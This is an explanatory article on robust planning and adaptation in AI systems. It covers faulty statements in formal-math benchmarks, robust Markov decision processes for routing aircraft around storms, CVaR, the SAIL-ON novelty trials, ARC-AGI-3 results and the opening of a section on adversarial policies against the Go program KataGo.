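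The study searched for such faults in five widely used sets of problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Automatic checks of 13 versions, with 10,318 problems in all, produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings, for example that a formula might divide by zero, and many are probably harmless. A language model that reviewed the ProverBench warnings dismissed 35 per cent of them without dismissing any confirmed error. The versions also overlap, so the same fault can count several times. For both reasons, the total doesn't mean that nearly half of the problems are wrong.

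For 398 of the findings, the computer could prove that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample. More than half of these came from ProverBench, mostly because it declared problems as axioms.

The faults can make a prover look worse or better than it is. The researchers corrected 20 statements with proven faults and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. But scores fell on a version of ProofNet in which people had strengthened statements that were too weak. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the problems are sound.

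Similar faults affect systems that automatically translate everyday language into formal statements. Gupta and Joshi cite one that translates a language model's answers and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. Since Lean checked the proofs, translation is the most likely source of most of the errors.

Several methods can catch part of the problem:

- **Search for counterexamples.** *MechGeo* (2026) presents a system that proved 12 of 14 olympiad geometry statements and found counterexamples to the other two, which lacked necessary assumptions. After experts had repaired them, it proved those as well.
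- **Replace the conclusion.** *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) swaps the conclusion of a theorem for a meaningless one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the conditions probably contradict each other. The idea came from a theorem about special functions that had passed an earlier review, in which a translation back into ordinary language seemed faithful.
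- **Compare the assumptions.** An audit in *ProofVMM* (2026) found a result that relied on five unproven assumptions but was linked to a target that had none. The proof may be valid, but it does not reach the target.

Searching for counterexamples detects only false statements, and replacing the conclusion detects only empty ones. Neither method detects a statement that is true and meaningful but easier than the one intended. Detecting that requires comparing the formal statement with the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models for this on 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the faults, but only 24 per cent of the faults it reported were real, so a person still had to review its reports.

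## Planning when the probabilities are uncertain

A planner can find the best plan for a model that differs from the real world. Many plans depend on estimated probabilities, and a small error in an estimate can change which plan is best.

Suppose a dispatcher can send a flight around a storm or towards it. Flying around it is worth 5. Flying towards it is worth 10 if the storm clears in time and 0 if it does not. If the chance of clearing is 0.7, flying towards the storm is worth 7 on average, so it is the better choice. But if the true chance might be as low as 0.4, that average might be only 4. A robust planner compares the worst-case averages, 5 and 4, and chooses the detour.

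Cautiously taking the detour loses 2 on average if the estimate of 0.7 was right, and gains only 1 if the true chance is 0.4. The two methods agree whenever the lowest plausible chance is above 0.5.

### Storms as a Markov decision process

A real flight involves a series of such choices, with new information arriving between them. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define an MDP by its states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward for each step, and the starting point. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies how to choose an action in each state.

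Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, used an MDP to route an aircraft around storms. Weather caused about 80 per cent of air traffic delays in the United States in June 2000 and June 2001. Planners usually treated areas with predicted storms as closed, although forecasts then had a false-alarm rate of 75 per cent and detected only 28 per cent of storms.

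The model's state consists of the aircraft's position and a list of which storm zones are active. The weather report changes every 15 minutes, and the aircraft then picks the next point to fly to. With *m* storm zones there are 2^*m* possible weather patterns, so ten zones give 1,024.

To find the best policy, a computer works backwards from the destination. If *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on, then

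*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′) *V*(*s*′) ]

This is the Bellman equation, where *r* is the immediate reward for action *a*, *p*(*s*′) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the routing problem, the goal is to minimize distance, so "max" becomes "min".

### The robust version

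The best policy for an MDP can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out. Their remedy is to replace the single distribution *p* with an uncertainty set *U*(*s*, *a*) of distributions that might be true:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ min over *p* ∈ *U*(*s*, *a*) of ( *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′) *V*(*s*′) ) ]

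The planner can imagine an opponent who chooses new probabilities after every action. Nilim and El Ghaoui show in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that planning recursively finds the best policy against this opponent. They also show that it makes no difference whether the planner or the opponent commits first.

The uncertainty set can come from past records. In the storm example, an active storm was still there 15 minutes later in 80 cases out of 100. The best estimate of the probability that a storm persists is therefore 0.8, but other values also fit the record fairly well. Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong keep every value that makes the record likely enough. For this one probability, 95 per cent confidence gives a range from about 0.715 to 0.870.

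Suppose an aircraft can take a detour now, which adds 30 minutes, or continue towards the storm. If it continues, it loses no time if the storm clears, but must take a late detour that adds 36 minutes if the storm persists. If the probability that the storm persists is 0.8, continuing adds 28.8 minutes on average, which is less than the detour now. If the probability is 0.870, continuing adds 31.3 minutes on average, so the robust planner takes the detour now.

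With 1,000 past cases and the same 80 per cent rate, the range narrows to between 0.775 and 0.824. Continuing then adds at most 29.7 minutes on average, so the robust planner also continues. More data can therefore make a robust plan less cautious, but the effect is gradual because ten times as many cases only reduce the width of the range to about a third.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), a working paper from Imperial College London, turns this into a guarantee. If the set contains the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence, the policy will do no worse than its calculated worst case, with at least 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee covers average results, not individual flights, and it fails if future storms behave differently from past ones.

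The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Nilim and El Ghaoui advise against giving each probability its own interval. When an action can lead to many states, separate intervals let the opponent push many probabilities to their limits at once, even though the data make that combination very unlikely. A set based on the likelihood of all the data excludes most of these combinations and takes little extra computation.

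Nilim and colleagues tested their method on a simulated flight of 360 nautical miles with one possible storm on the route. Treating the storm zone as closed made the flight 51.5 per cent longer. An ordinary MDP policy with the exact probabilities reduced the delay to 8.02 per cent, but errors in the probabilities raised this to at least 25.1 per cent. When the probabilities were uncertain, the robust policy had almost 10 per cent less delay than the ordinary one. The robust policy took 8.32 seconds to compute, compared with 3.83 seconds for the ordinary one.

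Most of the improvement therefore came from waiting for new weather reports before committing to a detour, and robustness added a smaller gain. The scenario also favoured waiting, because the storm zone was a stationary strip 384 miles long and 8 miles thick, and going around it meant an unusually long detour. The method handles one aircraft at a time. It is limited to about ten storms because the number of weather patterns doubles with each additional storm.

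### How much the opponent may control

The robust Bellman equation works because the opponent's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. Researchers call this condition rectangularity because the allowed values form a box, in which each coordinate can vary separately. In the strictest version, the uncertainty is independent for every state-action pair. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that this version can produce overly conservative policies.

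An example adapted from one by Grand-Clément shows why. An airline sends one flight a day for ten days through either of two mountain passes. One pass is always clear and the other is always in fog, but the airline doesn't know which. How many flights it can expect to get through depends on what the planner allows the opponent to do.

| What the opponent may do | Best plan | Flights that get through, on average |
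|---|---|---|
| Put fog in either pass or both | None helps | 0 |
| Put fog in one pass, chosen again each day | Toss a coin every day | 5 |
| Put fog in the same pass every day | Toss a coin on the first day, then use the clear pass | 9.5 |

In the first row, the two actions are independent, so the opponent can block both passes, which never happens in reality. In the second row, the uncertainty is independent only between states, so the two passes can be linked. The opponent cannot see the coin, so half the flights get through. The airline can benefit from what it learns on the first day only in the third row.

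More realistic assumptions are harder to compute with. When the uncertainty is independent across states but not necessarily across the actions within a state, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, and each step of the recursion requires solving a small game. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reduces that game to a few simpler problems for a broad class of ambiguity sets.

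Without such a condition, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Grand-Clément proves the hardness using the classic problem of deciding whether a tour of a network can visit every point once and return to the start. If a planner earns a reward only at the starting point, an opponent who wants to delay the next reward as long as possible has to find such a tour.

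Grand-Clément also shows that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount only if the uncertainty is independent by state after adding all mixtures of the allowed models. Another method may still work for a particular problem if it has enough structure.

One such method, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets the opponent make the probabilities differ from the best estimate at most *k* times during the plan. The planner adds the number of deviations so far to the state and can then work backwards as before.

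Suppose the dispatcher must choose between a safe 5 and a risky option with an estimated value of 7, three times in a row. With no deviations, taking the risk each time is worth 21. An unlimited opponent can reduce the risky option to 4 every time, so the dispatcher can guarantee at most 15, by choosing the safe option three times. If the opponent can interfere only once, the dispatcher can guarantee 18 by taking the first risk. If the opponent interferes with that choice, it is worth 4 and the other two risks are worth 7 each, for a total of 18. If not, the dispatcher gets 7 from the first choice and can guarantee at least 11 from the other two, for a total of at least 18.

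This requires the planner to detect when a deviation has happened, which is difficult in practice because a storm that persists is compatible with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.87.

### Planning for the bad outcomes

Robust planning guards against errors in the probabilities, whereas risk-averse planning aims to avoid the worst outcomes and may take the probabilities as correct. One measure of those outcomes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share α of results. In an example from Dietterich, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes averaged 3.06. A policy that maximised CVaR raised that average to 3.94 but gave up some of the best outcomes.

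In the dispatcher's problem, the risky route is worth 0 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.7. The worst half of its outcomes consists of all the zeros and enough of the tens to make up the other 0.2, so

CVaR = (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.5 = 4

This is the value the risky route had when its chance of success fell to 0.4. The match follows from a theorem in Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. They imagine an opponent who multiplies the probability of each transition by some factor. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1, and along any possible path the product of all the factors must not exceed a budget η. The theorem says that

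CVaR at level 1/η = the lowest average result that this opponent can cause

This is because a path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the opponent's factors also multiply into one factor for the whole path. The budget lets the opponent make any path up to η times as likely. The opponent does the most harm by moving all the probability onto the worst 1/η of the outcomes, and the average of those outcomes is the CVaR. In the example, η is 2, so the opponent can double the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.6.

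The budget applies to the whole path. An opponent with η = 2 that doubles the chance of a bad event at the first step has no budget left to make later bad events on that path more likely. This limit makes the opponent much weaker than the one in the robust Bellman equation, which can choose the worst probabilities at every step.

Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that had to cross a grid of 3,312 positions without hitting any of 80 obstacles. They computed policies on one map, then moved some of the obstacles by one square to imitate measurement errors. In 400 runs, the policy that minimised average cost failed more than 120 times. The policy that minimised the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.11 failed 5 times, and the average cost of its successful runs was only 4 per cent higher. The theorem does not cover this kind of map error, so the result is evidence of some wider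 robustness, though from a single map.

The theorem is sound, but the algorithm that Chow and colleagues proposed for finding the best policy is not always correct. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with only one decision. The algorithm tracks how much of the budget the opponent has assigned to each possible next state and lets the planner choose an action with that knowledge, but in the real problem the planner has to commit to a policy first. The algorithm can therefore overestimate how well its policy performs, however finely it divides the risk levels. Several later algorithms had the same flaw, including one for motion planning in automated vehicles.

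The calculation still correctly measures the CVaR of a fixed policy. An older method, which includes the total reward so far in the state, also remains valid but needs more computation. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found a problem in which no single policy of the kind that Chow and colleagues' algorithm computes is best at every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

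### Diagnosis with a range of probabilities

Uncertain probabilities also affect programs that only have to judge whether something is true. Suppose a disease affects between 1 and 5 per cent of patients like the one in the surgery. A test detects 90 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. If *p* is the probability of disease before the test, the probability after a positive result is

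0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

This is 15 per cent for *p* = 0.01 and 49 per cent for *p* = 0.05. The result always rises with *p*, so these are the limits of the range.

Whether such a wide range matters depends on the decision. If treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 10 per cent, the doctor should treat the patient wherever the true probability lies in the range, so the decision is robust. If the threshold is 30 per cent, the right decision depends on where in the range the true probability lies. A second positive test, with errors independent of those of the first, raises the range to between 77 and 94 per cent, which makes the decision to treat robust at either threshold.

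Credal networks apply the same idea to many connected facts, such as diseases, symptoms and test results, by storing a set of probability distributions instead of one. Checking the two ends of an interval is no longer enough, because the uncertain probabilities interact. Dietterich notes that exact calculation is generally intractable, although efficient methods exist for some restricted networks.

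Dietterich also describes work by Chen, Choi and Darwiche on a different kind of robust diagnosis, one that further tests would not overturn. Their method chooses the test most likely to lead to such a diagnosis, whereas a common approach is to choose the test with the highest expected value of information.

### Policies learned in simulation

Nobody can write down all the transition probabilities for a robot hand holding a slippery object. Engineers usually train a neural network in a simulator, where mistakes don't damage the robot, and then transfer the learned policy to the real hand. The simulator's friction, weights and delays never match reality exactly, so the policy may fail on the real hand.

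Domain randomisation changes these properties at random during training. The network looks for parameters θ that achieve

max over θ of the average, over simulators *m*, of the reward that θ earns in *m*

This objective is an average, so a policy can score well despite a rare disaster. A policy that earns 100 in 95 per cent of the simulators and 0 in the rest averages 95, and ranks above one that always earns 90. A minimax objective would rank the second policy higher. Randomisation is much simpler than minimax, though, because it requires no search for the worst simulator.

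In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in this way to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The training program widened the range of simulated conditions as the network improved. The real hand succeeded 60 per cent of the time on scrambles that took 15 turns to undo, and 20 per cent on the hardest ones, which took 26. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so these figures measure only how well the hand could handle the cube.

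Another approach trains a second network, the opponent, to disturb the robot, for example by pushing it, and rewards the opponent when the robot does badly. The robot's policy and the opponent improve in turn, so the opponent faces a policy that keeps adapting rather than a finished one. This approximates the game in the robust Bellman equation without requiring a list of probabilities, and the limit on the opponent's force is the perturbation budget. The method gives no guarantee, because the opponent may never find the most harmful push, just as an attack during adversarial training may miss the worst change to an image.

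Both methods prepare a policy for a world that behaves unexpectedly. A robot can also go wrong because its sensors give a false picture of a world that behaves normally. A method called CARRL, which MIT AeroAstro's *Algorithm helps artificial intelligence systems dodge "adversarial" inputs* describes, addresses this after training. It starts with a network that estimates the future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) of each action, and assumes that the true state *s* lies within some distance ε of the observed one. It then chooses the action that achieves

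max over *a* of [ min over *s* within ε of the observation of *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

The researchers tested CARRL on the video game Pong, in which a paddle must hit a moving ball, with an adversary that made the ball appear lower than it was. CARRL won more games than standard methods as the adversary grew stronger. It places the paddle in the middle of the region where the ball might be. If the paddle covers 3 units on either side of its centre and the ball's observed position may be wrong by up to 2, the paddle always meets the ball. If the error can be up to 4, no paddle position covers everywhere the ball might be.

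In a simulated test of collision avoidance, two agents had to swap places while an adversary altered one agent's view of the other. CARRL gave the other agent more room as the assumed error, ε, grew. When ε was too large, it behaved as though the other agent could be anywhere nearby and stayed away from its own destination. Michael Everett, the study's lead author, suggests using the value at which this happens as an upper limit when tuning ε.

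The protection also depends on the network's estimates of *Q*. If the network wrongly assigns a high value to a dangerous action, checking every position within ε will not reveal the mistake.

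## Game-playing agents when the rules change

A robust planner is prepared only for changes that its designers included in the uncertainty set. To study changes outside that set, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Jensen and colleagues say it aims to find the scientific principles for detecting, characterising and adapting to novelty. Researchers built agents that could play a game, then changed the game without giving the agents any notice.

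The games included Monopoly, a Minecraft task in which the player has to craft a pogo stick, and Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs hidden among blocks.

An agent that does not recognise a change can fail repeatedly. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, describe a simulated mission to destroy an ammunition store near two missile launchers. When the missiles' range increased, the agent did not recognise the change and kept sending aircraft, which the missiles shot down.

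### Eight levels of novelty

SAIL-ON sorted novelties into eight levels. The agents' developers used slightly different lists, so some of the examples below are only the closest match.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things with no will of their own | A Monopoly property has a new price |
| 2. Agents | Characters with a will of their own | A thief steals the player's materials |
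| 3. Actions | What other agents can do | A missile launcher becomes mobile |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | A Monopoly property takes up several spaces |
| 5. Interactions | How things affect each other | Red birds can fly through platforms |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everything | Gravity changes |
| 7. Goals | What other agents want | Missile crews hunt the aircraft instead of guarding the store |
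| 8. Events | Changes that no agent causes | A storm affects the birds' flight |

The programme began with level 1, went on to levels 2 to 5, and finished with levels 6 to 8. Higher-level changes are more complex but not necessarily harder to detect. Stronger gravity affects the first shot, while a loaded die, which is a level 1 change, may take dozens of rolls to notice.

Most novelties came in easy, medium and hard versions. For the missiles, these were ranges of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres. Chadwick and colleagues point out that a missile flying 51 kilometres is technically novel to an agent whose model uses a range of 50, but the difference would probably not affect the mission. They call this a nuisance novelty.

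### How the trials worked

Each trial was a series of games. After a number of games unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced one change, which lasted until the end of the trial. In Monopoly, a tournament had 20 to 50 games against three standard opponents. Some tournaments had no change, so that the evaluators could count false alarms. The agent could learn only from events in play, so it discovered a new property only when a player landed on it.

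Detecting more changes usually means raising more false alarms or waiting longer. Suppose someone loads a die so that it shows 1, 2 or 3 on 70 per cent of rolls instead of 50. If the agent raises an alarm at 35 or more low rolls out of 50, it detects the loaded die 57 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects a fair one 0.33 per cent of the time. If it waits for 100 rolls and requires at least 64 low ones, it detects the loaded die 92 per cent of the time with about the same rate of false alarms, but it has played for twice as long with the wrong odds. A game also has many features to monitor, and with 100 independent tests like this one, the agent would raise at least one false alarm in 28 per cent of trials where nothing had changed.

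Recovery is harder to score. Jensen and colleagues note that a change can make the task easier or harder, even for a perfect system. Comparing an agent's performance before and after the change can therefore mislead, since the agent might win more often simply because the new rules favour it. A fairer test compares it with an agent that faces the same change and does not adapt.

For the missile scenario, Chadwick and colleagues give 1 point for destroying the target, 0.5 for aborting the mission and 0 for failing with losses. An agent that recognises its plan is no longer safe can therefore get some credit for aborting, even if it has no better plan. The researchers record separately whether the agent detected the change and whether it described the change correctly.

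### One change in gravity, step by step

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, an agent that plans with a model written in PDDL+, a language that describes the agent's actions and what the world does on its own. In Science Birds, a collision is an event and a bird's flight is a process. The agent can choose when to launch the bird, but the flight then follows the model's laws.

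HYDRA identifies the objects on the screen by shape and colour, then assumes values for what it cannot observe, such as 10 health points for a pig and a gravity of 9.8. It chooses a pig, and a planner searches for a shot that will hit it.

Here is a simplified example of how it could respond to a change in gravity. The slingshot launches a bird at 28 metres per second, and the pig is 40 metres away at the same height. Without air resistance, a bird launched at speed *v* and angle θ under gravity *g* travels a distance of

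*v*² sin(2θ) / *g*

1. **Predict.** With *g* = 9.8, the distance is 80 sin(2θ). The planner chooses an angle of 15 degrees, which should land the bird on the pig after 1.48 seconds.
2. **Compare.** The evaluators have raised gravity to 12.25. The bird lands after 1.18 seconds, 8 metres short.
3. **Infer that the model is wrong.** A single miss could be noise, since the game reports positions imprecisely, and HYDRA deals with ordinary uncertainty by planning again from new observations. If the next shots also fall short, the model is probably wrong.
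4. **Search for a small repair.** The agent tries changes to the model and checks how well each one explains the recorded shots. A gravity of 12.25 fits both the distance and the time. A launch speed of about 25 also gives 32 metres, but the flight would take 1.32 seconds, so it fits less well.
5. **Replan.** The distance is now 64 sin(2θ), so the planner raises the angle to 19.3 degrees and hits the pig.

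An agent that attributed the change to launch speed in step 4 would have chosen the same new angle, because gravity and launch speed affect the shape of the path only through *g*/*v*². A repair can therefore be wrong about the cause and still produce a good shot. The mistake would matter later, for example when the agent predicts how hard a bird hits a block or how fast a tower falls.

Ordinary replanning would not have been enough, because it assumes that the model is accurate and that the agent needs only new information about the current state. With gravity still set to 9.8 in the model, the planner would choose 15 degrees again and miss by the same 8 metres.

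Repair can be quick because the model consists of separate parts. Gravity is a single number in the model, so the agent can change it and keep everything it knows about pigs, blocks and collisions. A person can also read the repair and judge whether it makes sense. Besides monitoring flight paths, HYDRA checks for a decline in its own performance and for objects that fit none of its known classes, which are also a problem for image classifiers.

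HYDRA can also change what it tries to do next. In the Minecraft task, it normally crafts the pogo stick and trades with other characters for the parts it lacks. If that fails, it explores other rooms, opens chests and tries to mine unfamiliar objects.

### Keeping several explanations

Charles River Analytics, an American research company, built an agent called Coltrane that represents its knowledge as probabilistic programs, which make random choices. In *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues use a die to explain the hierarchy in this knowledge. The individual rolls are at the bottom. Above them is the distribution that produces them, and above that is the type of die, which determines which distributions are possible.

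Coltrane looks for the lowest level that can explain a surprise. A long run of low numbers rules out a fair die but fits a loaded one. A roll of 8 rules out every die whose highest number is six. If the die shows "Go to Boardwalk", the agent needs a new type of die. Standard Bayesian updating can only compare explanations the agent already has, so Coltrane also runs statistical tests to check whether all of them are poor. If they are, it has detected a novelty and generates new explanations.

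Several explanations often fit an observed change equally well. If a Monopoly property costs twice as much as before, its rents may have doubled too, every property of that colour may have doubled in price, or only this one price may have changed. Coltrane keeps all of these hypotheses and updates its confidence in each as the game goes on. It plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and spends most of its time on the promising ones.

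More recent evidence favours keeping several hypotheses. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) compares simulated robot planners in worlds that their initial models describe incompletely. Planners that could not expand their models consistently failed. Planners that accounted for the uncertainty of each addition to their models succeeded more often than planners that treated each addition as certain.

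Agents trained by reinforcement learning don't store gravity as a separate number they can correct. Their knowledge of the game is spread across a neural network, so they need many more games to learn a new policy. Many also adjust less and less as training goes on, which makes sense only if the world stays the same. *NovelGym* (2024) describes SPOTTER, which combines the approaches by using a planner and learning new actions by reinforcement when the planner can't find a solution.

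### How well they recovered

Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Coltrane*, found that their agent's performance dropped when a novelty first appeared and typically recovered within a fraction of a single game. Later in the tournament, the agent played better than before the change. They report that a formal external evaluation also showed recovery to the original level or beyond. Better play after a change is good evidence that the agent can use new rules, but part of the gain may come from the new rules offering more opportunities.

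Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapted to certain types of novelty after few interactions, while policies trained in advance could become ineffective. HYDRA also played well when the rules did not change. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) tested it under those conditions on 25 random levels of each type. On the simple levels, every version of HYDRA beat three specialised Angry Birds agents, including the competition champion from 2016 to 2018.

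These results cover only some of the eight levels. None of HYDRA's three test games introduced a new kind of action or a new goal. Coltrane's early tests covered new entities, new attributes and some changes to the game's structure, but not the more complex levels.

### Could the designers have prepared?

These agents may have been ready for the novelties partly because their designers knew which classes to expect. Mohan and colleagues advise designers to model as many relevant aspects of the environment as they practically can, so that the agent has something to adjust when one of them changes. HYDRA can easily adjust to a change in gravity because its model already includes gravity. A storm might be much harder to handle if the model has no term for wind.

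Coltrane's developers say they gave it ordinary descriptions of each game and no specific preparation for the novelties. However, it prefers small changes to the existing rules, which is sensible when an evaluator has altered a familiar game but would help less in a game with entirely new rules.

The trials also introduced only one change at a time. Mohan and colleagues defend this by analogy with machine faults. If two parts each have a 1 per cent chance of failing independently, both fail only once in 10,000 cases. But real-world novelties often share a cause. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of NATO's 1999 bombing campaign against Serbia, in which the Serbian forces were better equipped than expected, forced aircraft to fly higher than planned and controlled their radar emissions in an unexpected way. An opponent also has good reason to change several things together.

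The objection weakens the claim that these agents can handle any surprise, but it does not make their results trivial. An agent that knows gravity might change still has to work out during play when it changes and by how much. Games that the designers have never seen are a stricter test.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The agent gets a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. Later levels combine the game's mechanisms in harder ways. The foundation has made 25 games public and keeps another 110 for its own tests and for a competition.

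About 500 members of the public played the games first. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions gets

(*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

and later levels carry more weight. *Schema* (2026) gives the full formula, which also limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a game has three levels, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. An agent matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and fails level 3. Its score is

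(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25 per cent

The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, so a score of 100 per cent does not mean that an agent plays like an average person.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that people could solve every game and that the best AI models scored below 1 per cent. The best AI scores rose above that level within months. The table shows results from the foundation's own tests. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other setup uses the memory features provided by the model's developer.

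| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December. The winning score in the competition for open systems, which had to run offline, was lower, at 72.56 per cent.

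The best models also learn from less experience than people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with memory features and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human testers received roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

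### What memory and world models added

Memory accounts for most of the difference between the two columns. The provider's version keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories to fit. At maximum reasoning effort, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent. With memory but reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent, so memory mattered more than reasoning effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

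Many teams went further and had the model write the game's rules as a program, which it could then use to test plans. This brings back HYDRA's loop, except that a language model writes the first version of the rules as well as the repairs. In *OPINE-World* (2026), a failed prediction stops the current plan, and the agent collects related examples before it repairs the program. *Tycho* (2026) describes one such repair in a maze game. When an interaction the agent had not seen before contradicted its program, the agent found the missing rule, added it and immediately planned with the corrected version.

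These systems greatly improved the scores of models that did poorly on their own. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 per cent on the 25 public games with a world model and memory, compared with 13.3 per cent in the foundation's test of the model alone. NVIDIA (2026) reports that another of its systems raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent. Neither comparison separates the effect of the world model from that of the other additions, such as memory.

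There is also evidence that extra machinery does not always help. *Tycho* includes a game in which building a model became counterproductive. ARC Prize noted at a midyear stage of the competition that one prize-winning entry had its best run with all of its extra machinery turned off. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. Frieder attributes its score of 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard to many design and training choices together. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score with memory alone, although it invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules. Engineers may no longer need to give the strongest models a separate world model.

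The sceptic's objection also applies to these systems, because engineers can tune the software around a model to the 25 public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, which can only raise the result. One competitor told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet rules out software built for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This makes the results in the table more convincing, and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent came from games that the foundation does not release.

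ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, and an agent enters each one knowing that it has everything to learn. Unlike SAIL-ON, ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether an agent notices that a model that worked for many games no longer does. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies this problem in language-model agents that use a computer's command line.

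## Go programs against opponents trained to beat them

The Monopoly agents in SAIL-ON played against standard opponents that had not been trained to exploit them. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to exploit the agent it plays against. It follows the same rules as any other player, so it can harm that agent only through the moves it chooses. The best-studied example comes from the board game Go.

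Go seems to favour robustness. The best programs are far stronger than any person, each turn offers a limited number of legal moves, and the programs train against themselves, so they always face an opponent that is trying to win. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, to test whether real self-play comes close to this.

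### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible next move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and each player's chance of winning. A tree search then checks these first impressions by repeating three steps:

1. Follow promising moves from the current position until they lead to a position that the search has not examined.
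2. Use the network to estimate the chance of winning from there.
3. Update the average estimate for every move along the way.

Each repetition is called a visit. In the basic version of this search, the next move to explore is the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average chance of winning found so far after the move, *P* is the probability the network gives the move, *n* is the number of visits to the move, *N* is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1, the best move so far has a *Q* of 0.6, and an untried move has a starting *Q* of 0.5 and a *P* of 0.001. The search won't try that move until 0.001√*N* reaches about 0.1, which takes roughly 10,000 visits. Search can therefore correct the network's mistakes, but only slowly when the network gives the right move a very low probability.

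The search plays better than the network alone. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program uses the search to play many games against itself, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices. A better network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

### How to capture a ring

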